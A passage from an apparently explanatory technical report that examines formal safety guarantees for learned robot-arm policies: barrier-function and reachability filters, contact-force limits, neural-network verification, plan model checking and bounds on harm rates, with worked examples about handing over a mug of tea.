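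The team tested π0.5 with and without the layer in 1,600 simulated episodes, with household objects placed near the target or directly in the arm's way.

| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-free episodes, gripper orientation fixed | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Collision-free episodes, full motion | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, gripper orientation fixed | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Task success, full motion | 57.8% | 67.5% |

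This is a large improvement, but 31 percent of episodes with full motion still included a collision. The team attributes the collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, wrong positions and over-aggressive filtering of the points, and says that unprotected parts of the arm also hit things. None of this contradicts the theorem, because its conditions did not hold, but a buyer who read only "theoretical guarantees" in the abstract would be badly misled about the collision rate. The team presents the results of its physical tests as a video, so they don't help establish the rate.

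Average task success rose because fewer knocked-over objects got in the robot's way, but it fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent in the longest tasks with full motion. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

Barrier functions can also enforce semantic constraints. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which describes another filter for VLAs, cites work by Brunke and colleagues that does this. For example, a rule against carrying a full mug over a laptop could become a forbidden region above the laptop. The filter can then keep the mug out of that region, but no theorem shows that the region matches the rule. Speed is another problem. Li and colleagues contrast geometric filters, which run at every control step, with monitoring by vision-language models about once a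 second, which is too slow for an arm already close to a hand.

### Reachable sets and people

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a system could enter. For starting states $X_0$, inputs $U$ and disturbances $W$, the reachable set at time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \{\,\chi(t;\,x_0,u(\cdot),w(\cdot)) \;:\; x_0\in X_0,\ u(\tau)\in U,\ w(\tau)\in W \text{ for all } \tau\le t\,\}$$

where $\chi$ is the state that the system reaches from $x_0$ under the inputs $u$ and disturbances $w$. In general nobody can compute this set exactly. Software instead computes a larger set, built from simple shapes, that certainly contains it. If the larger set avoids every forbidden state, the real system does too. The drawback is that the larger set may include states the robot could never enter, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary.

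Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed this method for arms that work beside people. SARA shield, the filter that Thumm and colleagues describe, repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. Plan one short step of the intended motion, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. Compute the space that each part of the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking errors.
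3. Compute the space that each part of the person's body could occupy, allowing for any movement up to 1.6 metres per second, measurement error and sensor delay.
4. If the check succeeds, execute the short step. Otherwise, carry out the stop that passed the check in the previous cycle.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which the method treats as safe, and it takes a step only if it will still have a verified way to stop afterward.

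In the original version of this check, the two spaces were not allowed to overlap while the arm was moving. SARA shield permits an overlap if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold for the body part and the shape of the tool. It also uses the reachable sets to work out whether the arm could clamp the person against a table or between two of its own links. A trapped hand can't move away with the impact, so it may need a far lower limit. For the mug arm, with the effective moving mass of 1.5 kilograms assumed earlier, the paper's thresholds for a hand give these speeds:

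| Contact with a hand | Energy limit | Highest speed at 1.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt tool, clamped or free | 0.49 J | 0.81 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand free to move | 0.375 J | 0.71 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand clamped | 0.02 J | 0.16 m/s |

A mug with a chipped rim could therefore move more than four times as fast in open space as near the table top. These limits are injury thresholds, which allow more force than the mug arm's own limit of 30 newtons. At 0.49 joules, the spring formula gives a peak force of about 157 newtons for a hand with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre.

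Telling the two kinds of contact apart lets the robot get further along its planned path. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated an arm moving beside them. With a blunt tool, an arm using SARA shield got 93 percent as far as an unprotected one. Treating every contact as clamping lowered this to 82 percent, and stopping before any possible contact lowered it to 59 percent. An arm that stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 metres of its base got only 7 percent as far.

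The team also measured contact on hardware. They drove a physical arm into a certified force sensor five times for each of 20 combinations of tool shape and body part, and no reading exceeded its limit. In another 150 contacts, the arm hit a pendulum and transferred less energy than the threshold every time. These results are weak statistical evidence. For any one combination, five contacts without excessive force give a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 45 percent on the rate of excessive force. The measurements are more convincing as a check on the proof, since they would probably have revealed a serious error in the arm's modelled mass or speed.

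The proof covers only the impact itself. When a hand is pinned against a table, the force after the first half second also matters, and SARA shield handles that force with a separate reaction. In the tests, a force sensor on the tool triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds. The proof also assumes that the person does not actively move into a painful contact, so the guarantee does not cover someone who swings an arm into the robot, even though the method allows for such movement when it predicts where the person could be.

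### Stopping or steering away

The same group has applied the method to learned policies that produce action chunks. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, present PACS, which turns each chunk into a smooth path and lets the filter slow or stop the arm along that path but never move it off the path. A policy trained on camera images and joint angles, without speeds, can continue after a pause because the arm is still in a position like those in the training data.

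PACS was tested on a physical arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and fed a person with a fork, though a printed face replaced the person in the measured feeding trials. Without the filter, the policies violated a safety constraint 56 percent of the time, averaged over four combinations of task and policy, and at least once in every rollout. With it, there were no violations in 30 rollouts per combination, and average task success was 80 percent, compared with 79 percent without it. A violation means that the robot broke the formal condition on distance or energy, which it can do without hurting anyone. Having no violations in all 120 rollouts supports an upper bound of only about 2.5 percent on the chance of a violation per rollout, so any stronger claim rests on the proof.

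In the sorting task, a filter based on barrier functions completed 43 percent of rollouts and PACS completed 80 percent. The barrier filter pushed the arm away from the person into positions from which the policy often failed to recover. In contrast, when Beaudin and colleagues replaced X-Safe's evasive movement with a stop, task success fell from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck beside obstacles. The two results are compatible because the obstacles differ. Waiting works when a person reaches across a table, since the person soon moves away, but it doesn't help with a stationary obstacle such as a bin wall. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

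X-Safe also shows that a guarantee can differ greatly from a measured rate. It samples 1,024 joint positions at a time from a region around the arm, and cuts away parts of the region until few of the samples are in collision. With the published settings, there is at most a 0.5 percent chance that more than 2 percent of the remaining volume is unsafe. This bounds the collision rate only if the policy picks its actions evenly from the region, and a policy reaching between two cans may head for the unsafe 2 percent every time. The 0.5 percent chances also add up over successive actions, so after 200 actions the bound on the chance that at least one region exceeded the 2 percent limit reaches 100 percent and no longer guarantees anything.

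The measured results were far better than that. In 200 simulated episodes of picking a can from a cluttered bin, the share of time steps in collision fell from 31.3 percent to 0.04 percent, while task success fell from 73 to 66 percent. RAIL, an earlier method with a guarantee based on reachable sets, had collisions in 0.8 percent of time steps in the same task. RAIL's proof is supposed to rule out collisions, so either one of its assumptions failed or the two methods use different definitions of a collision.

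### When touching is the task

Because SARA shield limits the arm's energy when it makes contact, it does not have to model most of what happens during the contact. But a robot that wipes a table or inserts a plug has to keep pressing, so a proof about the force needs a model of the contact.

Friction is difficult to include because its effect changes abruptly. A mug held between two fingers stays put if

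$$2\mu N \ge m_c\, g$$

where $N$ is the force from each finger, $\mu$ the friction coefficient, $m_c$ the mass of the mug and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.4-kilogram mug needs about 4 newtons per finger if $\mu$ is 0.5, but about 20 if the mug is wet and $\mu$ is 0.1. Below that force it slides. A camera can't measure $\mu$, so a filter that limits the grip to 10 newtons to protect thin cups may drop a wet one.

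Impacts cause a different problem, because a barrier function limits how fast a smoothly changing quantity may change, but speed and force can jump within a few milliseconds in a collision. The earlier proof that the mug arm stays below 30 newtons avoided this problem by assuming that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact. If they instead take 50 milliseconds to react and keep the arm moving at 0.15 metres per second until then, the arm compresses the hand by 7.5 millimetres and the force reaches about 188 newtons instead of 29. To stay below 30 newtons with that delay, the arm would have to touch the hand at no more than about 24 millimetres per second.

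Soft objects add uncertainty about stiffness and shape. A fingertip yields easily until its pad is pressed flat against the bone, then becomes much stiffer, so a stiffness value that is accurate for a light touch can be too low for a squeeze. Cloth can fold in more ways than a short list of numbers can describe.

A force-limiting barrier function handles the simplest case. It uses the margin $h = F_{\max} - F$ between the permitted and the current force. If the surface behaves like a spring of stiffness $k_s$, the force rises at a rate $k_s v$, and the barrier condition with $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ becomes

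$$v \le \frac{\gamma\,(F_{\max}-F)}{k_s}$$

With a force limit of 30 newtons, a hand stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and $\gamma=10$ per second, the arm may move forward at up to 12 millimetres per second at first contact and up to 4 millimetres per second once the force reaches 20 newtons. The force stays within the limit if the stiffness has a known upper bound, the sensor measures the whole contact force, and the arm is already slow enough when contact begins. If the hand is twice as stiff as assumed, the force rises twice as fast at the same speed. A fast force sensor can correct for much of this error, because the permitted speed falls as the measured force rises, but a slow one may register the force too late.

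Which force the limit applies to also matters. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) reports a test in which a person pushed on the tool of an arm whose controller could apply at most 20 newtons. The controller reached its limit when the push was 16 newtons. The person then pushed with 20 to 25 newtons, and the tool stopped after moving 5.4 millimetres because friction in the joints resisted the rest of the force. The contact force exceeded 20 newtons even though the controller stayed within its limit throughout.

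Real contact forces vary a great deal even at a fixed speed. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts on a measuring device at 0.4 metres per second. The force averaged 98 newtons with a standard deviation of 44, partly because the arm did not always hit the device squarely. Correcting for foam padding raises the average to 117 newtons and the standard deviation to 53. The paper calls its two force models conservative because their predictions, 175 and 210 newtons, are above the measured forces. Both predictions are above the average, but a formal bound has to hold for the hardest impact. If the corrected forces followed a bell curve, about one impact in seven would exceed 175 newtons.

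Precomputed reachable sets have a similar weakness. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, finds that the sets provide firm safety guarantees while they remain valid but adapt poorly when the model is wrong or the contact changes quickly. Researchers are still extending these methods to tasks with deliberate contact. *Learning to Nudge* (2026) proposes a barrier function for robots that interact with objects in dense clutter.

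### Filters learned from data

For spilled liquid or a bag about to tear, nobody has a usable equation for the barrier. Some researchers therefore learn one. The underlying theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, defines the value of a state as the smallest safety margin that will occur from then on if the robot acts as well as possible:

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(x(t))$$

Here $\ell$ is the margin at one moment, and it is negative in forbidden states. If $V(x)$ is zero or positive, some sequence of commands keeps the robot out of the forbidden states forever, and a filter only has to intervene when $V$ gets close to zero. For systems with a few dimensions, software can calculate $V$ on a grid. A seven-jointed arm has seven angles and seven speeds, so a grid with 50 values for each would have about $6\times10^{23}$ points, and including the mug or the tea would add more.

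A latent-space filter replaces the state with a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from camera images. A second network predicts how these numbers will change under a given action, and a third estimates $V$ from examples people have labelled as safe or failed. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies learned filters to robot hands that reorient an object, a task whose contacts are among the hardest to model.

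Each replacement removes part of the proof. The theorem holds only for the true $V$, which a trained network approximates, and the errors may be largest in situations missing from the data. The list of numbers may also be the same for a safe state and an unsafe one, such as a light and a hard grip that look the same on camera. Even an exact $V$ would then apply only to the learned model, not the robot. A learned filter may still prevent more spills than any formula, but only tests can show whether it does.

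Zhong and colleagues give their learned model a smaller role. It can change which permitted action the robot takes but can't expand the set of permitted actions. The guarantees come only from a separate safety filter. This separation matters because the full system still failed to predict 14 percent of collisions in simulated tests.

### How the assumptions fail

All these proofs depend on perception. SARA shield requires a person's position to within a known error, which the team obtained from a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. In a kitchen, a cupboard door may hide a person's hand from the camera, and a 2-centimetre margin would not help then. Beaudin and colleagues enlarged an obstacle by 2 millimetres to cover their camera's calibration error, and recorded no collisions in 20 runs. That margin would not help if the camera failed to detect the obstacle at all.

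The model of the arm's motion can also be wrong. If the mug arm carries a heavy teapot and can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 0.35 metres per second takes 3.8 centimetres, which is more than the 3 centimetres the arm is guaranteed to have. Zhong and colleagues state that they claim no guarantee for unmodelled loads, sensor blind spots or non-rigid obstacles.

Even a short delay can break a barrier function's guarantee. Under the rule that limits the approach speed to ten times the clearance per second, with 20 commands a second and up-to-date measurements, an arm starting 5 centimetres from a hand halves the distance at each step and never touches it. If each measurement is one step old, the arm moves 2.5 centimetres in the first step, then another 2.5 in the second because it still uses the 5-centimetre measurement, and reaches the hand at half a metre per second. The proof must also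 be based on the longest delay rather than the usual one. In the tests in *Toward Interaction Dynamics*, 99 percent of control cycles took no more than about 2.2 milliseconds, but the longest took 5.67.

The fourth assumption is that a safe action exists. Two constraints can conflict, as when a wet paper cup collapses under any grip firm enough to hold it. Braking can also be hazardous. A steady deceleration of 5 m/s² tilts the surface of a liquid by 27 degrees, so a full mug of tea may spill over the hand that the filter is protecting.

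An action can also pass the local safety check but leave the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a safe dead end. Its method reranks a few proposed actions by the options each is likely to leave available. In six simulated settings, the method lowered the average safety cost by between 2 and 58 percent, and task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. A safe dead end need not be dangerous if the robot can stay where it is, but it becomes dangerous when stopping is itself harmful, such as when someone's fingers are trapped.

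### A list of things to test

A sceptic could conclude that a proof with so many conditions is worth little, and the collision rate of AEGIS supports that view. The reply is that the conditions tell an engineer exactly what to measure. For the mug arm they would look like this:

| Condition in the proof | Test |
|---|---|
| The measured distance is at most 2 cm too large | Compare the camera's figure with a motion tracker, in poor light and with the hand partly hidden |
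| Braking is at least 5 m/s² | Stop the arm from full speed with the heaviest permitted mug, in every part of its workspace |
| The total delay is at most 50 ms | Log every control cycle under full computing load and look at the longest |
| The hand's stiffness is at most 25,000 N/m | Press a measuring device against many hands, including fingers held against a table edge |
| Stopping is safe from every permitted state | Stage stops with a full mug and with a trapped dummy hand |

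Most of these tests cost less than handovers and put nobody at risk. An arm can brake thousands of times in a day, and its software can log every control cycle. When a test fails, engineers can also see what to fix. If braking reaches only 4 m/s², they put that figure into the formula and lower the speed limit from 0.35 to 0.33 m/s. After a harmful handover in an ordinary trial, the cause may remain unknown.

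This reply is convincing for braking and delay, which depend on the machine. It is weaker for perception, because nobody can list every way a camera might miss a hand, and perception tests have the same sampling problems as tests of the whole robot. The table also contains only the conditions that someone wrote into the proof. For example, the stopping-distance formula assumes that the arm's base is bolted down. If an engineer mounts the arm on a wheeled cart, the arm could pass every test in the table and still hit the hand when the cart rolls.

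## Proofs about the neural network and the task plan

Methods that prove properties of a robot's motion correct the policy's commands after it issues them, without examining the policy. Researchers also try to prove properties of the neural network, for example that it never commands a fast approach when a person's hand is close. They also try to prove properties of the task plan, the list of steps the robot is meant to follow.

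### Bounding a network's output

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the verification question for a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

$$\exists x:\ \mathcal{P}(x) \wedge \mathcal{Q}(\mathcal{N}(x))$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ describes the inputs of interest and $\mathcal{Q}$ the forbidden outputs. In words, is there any input in the set for which the output is forbidden? A solver can find such an input, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

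Suppose a tiny network sets the mug arm's approach speed $y$, in centimetres per second, from the clearance $x$ in centimetres:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-3), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The two hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The speed must never exceed 3 when the clearance is between 2 and 6.

Interval bound propagation passes this whole range through the network at once. The first unit's output lies between 1 and 5, and the second's between 0 and 3. The upper bound on $y$ is therefore $5-0=5$ and the lower bound is $1-3=-2$. Since 5 is above the limit, the method can't prove that $y$ stays within it.

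The network does satisfy the rule. An output of 5 would need a clearance of 6 in the first unit and at most 3 in the second, but both units receive the same clearance. The true output always lies between 1 and 2. The calculation treated the units as independent, although they rise together, so it produced a range of width 7 instead of 1. In a deeper network, the calculation for the next layer would start from this overly wide range and usually widen it further.

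If we cut the input range into four pieces, each a centimetre wide, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for the first piece and 3 for the others, which proves the rule. But a network with ten inputs, each cut into four, has about a million combinations to check.

### Splitting into cases

Complete solvers, which always reach an answer given enough time, can instead split the problem into cases by whether a unit is on or off. In the example, the first unit is always on. If the second is off, $x$ is at most 3, so $y = x-1$ is at most 2. If it is on, $y = (x-1)-(x-3) = 2$. The two cases together give the exact upper bound on $y$, which is 2.

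Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 64 such units allow up to $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers avoid checking most of these cases. Marabou, a widely used solver, treats the network as linear equations with an either-or condition for each ReLU, and splits a condition only when it has to. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning solver, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds and makes them as tight as possible. It splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose, and discards each case as soon as its bounds rule out a forbidden output.

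The problem is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can quickly find one or rule one out for every network. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of clauses like "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\max(0,\,c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Further units reject inputs other than 0 and 1. The network can then produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle.

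### The networks that solvers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, by proof or by counterexample. The benchmarks differed greatly in the size of the network and the set of inputs:

| Network | Weights | Set of inputs | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 settled |
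| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image with changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image with every pixel value changed by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 proved, the rest unsettled |

OpenVLA has about fifty times as many weights as VGG-16, which has 138 million. Kim and colleagues, in their paper on modular guardrails, put the newer π0.6 at about 5 billion. The benchmark's transformers are a closer comparison because VLAs are also built around transformers, but OpenVLA is about 100,000 times their size. The benchmark's designers made these transformers shallow and narrow to help the solvers, and the resulting networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. A VLA with a diffusion or flow-matching decoder also runs part of its network several times for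 each action, so a solver would have to carry its bounds through every pass.

Solvers can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than the overall winner. That might be a real advance, but the designers had removed the questions with known counterexamples, so this benchmark was unlikely to reveal a false proof. The organisers scored ten of ACT's results elsewhere as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for solvers to output their proofs, which a separate program could then check.

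### "All images containing a hand"

Size may turn out to be the easier obstacle, since solvers and computers improve. A proof that the mug arm's policy slows down whenever a hand is in view also needs a formal description of every image that contains a hand, which nobody can write in terms of pixel values. A second network could label the images, but the proof would then cover only the images it labels as containing a hand, including those it labels wrongly.

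Researchers substitute sets of images that they can define. The most common kind is a single photograph plus small changes to its pixel values. This covers some camera noise, but not a photograph of the same hand a centimetre to the left. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark, designed with indoor robots in mind, instead describes camera movement, with shifts of about 10 micrometres or turns of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one centimetre of movement in one direction would take about 500 such sets for a single scene.

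A generative network can give a proof a larger set of images to cover. In another benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle a chosen distance ahead. Its five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the drawn image, and the solver checks the two networks together. α,β-CROWN answered 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A developer could train a similar generator to draw hands near a mug. A proof would then cover every image that the generator can draw within the chosen input ranges, but those images might not include a hand in an oven glove.

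Proofs about language inputs have the same problem. The safeNLP benchmark takes sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot, produces rewordings of each, and converts them into lists of 30 numbers. The solver then checks a small classifier on the smallest box containing all the rewordings of a sentence. The box may leave out a phrasing that nobody generated and include points that match no sentence. The solver doesn't check the large language model that turns sentences into numbers. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes.

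### FEARL: a small network that chooses the action

Corsi, Kim and Fox avoid both obstacles by changing what they verify. Their framework, FEARL, splits the policy into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller, which can be a VLA, takes the images and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers called the context vector. The safety module, which has two layers of 32 units, uses this vector and readings from simple safety sensors, such as distances or the robot's position, to choose the final action.

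A final function in the controller keeps every number in the context vector between −1 and 1. This gives the verifier a finite set to search, and the safety rule has to hold for every vector in that set:

$$s \in \mathcal{R} \ \Rightarrow\ \pi_S(s,z) \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{unsafe}} \quad\text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^{d}$$

Here $s$ is the sensor reading, $\mathcal{R}$ a region of readings, $z$ the context vector, $d$ its length and $\pi_S$ the safety module. If the controller mistakes a person for a coat stand, it still produces a vector between the limits, which the rule covers, so the proof does not require a definition of "all images containing a hand".

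In the indoor test, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal named in the instruction. Its safety sensor is a laser scanner that measures distance along 11 rays in front of it. One of the five rules forbids driving forward if the distances along the three middle rays are all 20 centimetres or less. The robot can move about 6 centimetres in a step, so the rule leaves some room to stop.

Training alone did not make the module obey its rules for every input. A verifier called ε-ProVe therefore searches for boxes of inputs in which the module obeys the rules. At run time, if the current input lies in a certified box, the robot executes the module's action unchanged. Otherwise, a filter checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

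| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Violation rate without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D test arena | 99.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA controller | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the filter, the robots broke no rule in any task. Corsi and colleagues call the performance loss small, which is fair for three of the rows. With the VLA, however, success fell by 12 points, although the filter replaced only about 1 percent of the actions. The search for certified boxes took 23 seconds to 55 minutes, and developers must repeat it only when the module or the rules change.

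The team also ran the indoor task on a physical robot, with a policy trained in simulation. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the filter, but collided in 27.8 percent of episodes without it. The success rate was 61.1 percent in both cases. With only 18 episodes, the 95 percent upper bound on the filtered robot's collision rate is still 15 percent, so the comparison with the unfiltered robot is more informative.

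### What FEARL's certificate covers

FEARL's certificate is probabilistic because ε-ProVe relies on sampled points. In the simulated tasks, the target is 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume breaks a rule. The certificate is therefore statistical evidence, although the paper refers to formal guarantees.

Like X-Safe's limit, the 0.5 percent is a share of volume, not of the time the robot spends there. Corsi and colleagues account for this in their bound on the violation rate with the filter on:

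$$\text{violation rate} \ \le\ \rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the 0.5 percent, $\mu$ the certified share of the inputs, and $\bar d$ the highest density of the robot's visits, compared with an even spread over all inputs. For the custom indoor controller, $\rho\mu$ is about 0.4 percent, so the bound passes 100 percent once $\bar d$ exceeds about 250. That module has 23 inputs. A robot that used only half the range of each would have a $\bar d$ of at least $2^{23}$, or about 8 million. The bound therefore says nothing useful about this robot, and the evidence that violations are rare comes from the test episodes.

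A complete solver might do better. The indoor module has only about 2,000 weights, fewer than the aircraft networks for which α,β-CROWN always reached an answer, so such a solver might be able to check each certified box exactly. But the module has more inputs than those networks, which could make this slow.

Even an exact proof would cover only the rules as written. The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, but it has no action for stopping or reversing. If obstacles are within 20 centimetres on both sides, the rules forbid all three actions. A thin table leg that blocks only one of the middle rays does not trigger the rule against driving forward.

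The sensor readings must also be right. On the physical robot, a ray with no valid reading counts as 3 metres of clear space, so a surface that returns no laser light is treated as open space. The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. If a hand appears 10 centimetres away on a ray that had been reading 3 metres, the five-scan average is still 68 centimetres after the fourth scan. It falls below 20 centimetres only with the fifth scan, nearly half a second after the hand appeared.

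Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on navigation, where the aim is to touch nothing. For the mug arm, a developer could give the safety module the wrist force and add a rule against pushing further once the force passes 20 newtons. The verifier could show that the module obeys this rule, but keeping the force below 30 newtons would still depend on the stiffness of the hand and the reaction time of the motors. Other rules do not fit the design, such as the paper's example of not placing a glass cup near the edge of a table, which requires recognising the glass from an image.

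### Checking the order of the steps

Many robots have a planner, often a language model, that breaks an instruction into named steps before a policy carries them out. Plans are much easier to verify than networks because they consist of a few steps and a few yes-or-no facts. For the mug arm, a plan could be to grasp the mug, carry it to the person's hand, wait until they hold it, open the gripper and move back. If the person doesn't take the mug within ten seconds, the arm puts it on the table and opens the gripper there.

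The engineer describes how each step changes the facts, and writes the rules in temporal logic. The earlier rule about keeping the gripper closed becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{lifted} \rightarrow (\text{closed}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{held})\bigr)$$

which means that whenever the arm has lifted the mug, the gripper stays closed until the person holds it. A program called a model checker then follows every branch of the plan. Ten yes-or-no facts allow at most 1,024 combinations, so it can examine all of them in a moment.

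The model checker would find a violation in this plan, because the arm opens its gripper at the table when nobody takes the mug. The plan is sensible and the rule is too strict, so the engineer replaces "held" with "held or on the table". A plan that opens the gripper before the person has hold of the mug still violates the corrected rule. Tests in which the person always takes the mug promptly could miss either mistake, but the model checker finds both without moving the arm.

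### From an instruction to a formula

A check of this kind is useless if the formula doesn't mean what the person asked for. Language models can translate instructions into temporal logic, but they make mistakes. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, bound how often this happens. For an instruction $\xi$ and a formula $\phi$, they guarantee

$$\Pr(\phi \equiv \xi) \ge 1-\alpha$$

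where $\equiv$ means that exactly the same robot plans satisfy both, and the user chooses $\alpha$. For example, "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

$$\mathbf{F}\,\bigl(\text{picked up red box} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,(\text{in storage} \wedge \text{put down})\bigr)$$

with $\mathbf{F}$ meaning "now or at some later step".

The method builds the formula one symbol at a time:

1. A language model answers the same question several times: which symbol comes next?
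2. The software discards invalid answers, merges answers with nearly the same meaning, and counts how often each remaining one occurs.
3. It keeps every answer whose frequency is above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If only one is left, that becomes the next symbol.
4. If several are left, a second language model goes through the same procedure, and the software keeps the answers that both models support.
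5. If there is still more than one, a person chooses. If none is right, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

To set the threshold, the developer collects instructions with known correct formulas. For each instruction, the software records the lowest frequency with which either model gave the correct answer at any step. Each instruction thus contributes one number, and the bound covers the whole formula.

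Sundarsingh and colleagues report success rates of up to 99 percent on new instructions, with people intervening as little as 0.378 percent of the time. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 36.5 to 4 percent.

The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that the person always chooses correctly. Even with a 99 percent guarantee, a robot that receives 50 instructions a day could fail to translate one correctly every two days on average. Some of those failures would be harmless stops, but the bound doesn't show how many. Merging similar answers can also cause mistakes. In the paper's worked example, the software treats "red package" as "red box", which would be wrong in a room that contains both.

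Even a perfect translation omits whatever the instruction omits. "Hand me the tea" contains nothing about force or spilling, so the correct formula doesn't either, and someone has to add rules about them separately.

### A correct plan that ends in a crushed finger

The arm can still injure a person even if the translation is right, the engineer has added the rule about the gripper, and the model checker has verified every branch of the plan. For example, the arm grasps a mug of tea and carries it to the person's hand, but the policy that performs the carrying step gets the distance wrong by a centimetre. The arm pushes the mug into the palm with 60 newtons and traps a finger against the edge of the table. The software sets "held" to true when the wrist sensor measures a steady force, and the push produces one. The gripper then opens, and the tea spills over the trapped hand.

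The recorded steps are in the approved order, and the gripper stayed closed until "held" was true. A gentle handover at 5 newtons would have produced the same record. Kim and colleagues warn in their survey that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe actions and to contact errors from which the robot can't recover.

The engineer could add the fact "force below 30 newtons" to the plan and require it at every step. The model checker would then need a description of the carrying step that specifies whether the fact stays true. If the engineer simply writes that it does, the plan passes the check, but the proof relies on an assumption that was itself in doubt.

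## Combining and comparing claims that rest on different evidence

A proof with a doubtful assumption can still support a bound on the harm rate if the developer measures how often the assumption fails. For example, the stopping-distance proof for the mug arm rules out one event, the moving arm hitting a resting hand. It assumes that the measured distance is at most 2 centimetres too large and that the arm starts braking within 50 milliseconds. Suppose for now that nothing else in the proof is in doubt, so the brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², the base stays in place and the filter checks every command.

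### Adding up the ways a proof can fail

Let $H$ be the event that the arm hits the hand during a handover, $A_1$ that the distance error exceeds 2 centimetres at some moment, and $A_2$ that braking starts too late. The proof shows that $H$ cannot happen unless $A_1$ or $A_2$ does, so

$$\Pr(H)\ \le\ \Pr(A_1 \cup A_2)\ \le\ \Pr(A_1)+\Pr(A_2)$$

The sum counts a handover twice if both assumptions fail in it. The sum is therefore never too low, even if one cause, such as an overloaded computer, makes both fail.

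Suppose the developer runs 600 tests of the distance measurement and 600 of the braking delay, and neither assumption ever fails. To have 95 percent confidence in the total, each bound may have only a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. The calculation for a clean record then gives

$$1-0.025^{1/600} \approx 0.61\%$$

for each assumption, and a total of 1.23 percent per handover. If the developer instead ran 600 complete handovers and the arm never hit the hand, the bound would be 0.50 percent. The direct test gives a bound less than half as high with half as many tests.

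The difference comes from testing the assumptions separately. If the developer had checked both in the same 600 runs and found no failure, the bound on $\Pr(A_1 \cup A_2)$ would also be 0.50 percent. With separate tests, each further assumption raises the bound. Five assumptions, each tested 600 times without a failure, would give a bound of 3.8 percent.

Each test also has to cover a whole handover, so the tester should record the largest error during the approach. If the filter reads the distance 50 times during an approach and the tester checks only one reading, the 0.61 percent applies to a single reading. The bound for the handover could be 50 times higher, or about 31 percent.

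### Why the looser bound can be worth having

Tests of assumptions are usually cheaper and safer than handovers, so the developer can run more of them. At ten seconds per stop, 10,000 braking tests take about 28 hours. The developer could then allow a 0.5 percent chance of error in the bound on the delay and 4.5 percent in the bound on the distance. If all 10,000 braking tests and 600 distance tests pass, the total falls to 0.57 percent, close to the result of the direct test.

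Failed assumptions are also useful warnings, because they usually occur more often than injuries. If the distance error exceeds 2 centimetres in five of 600 tests, the developer learns about the problem before the arm hits anyone.

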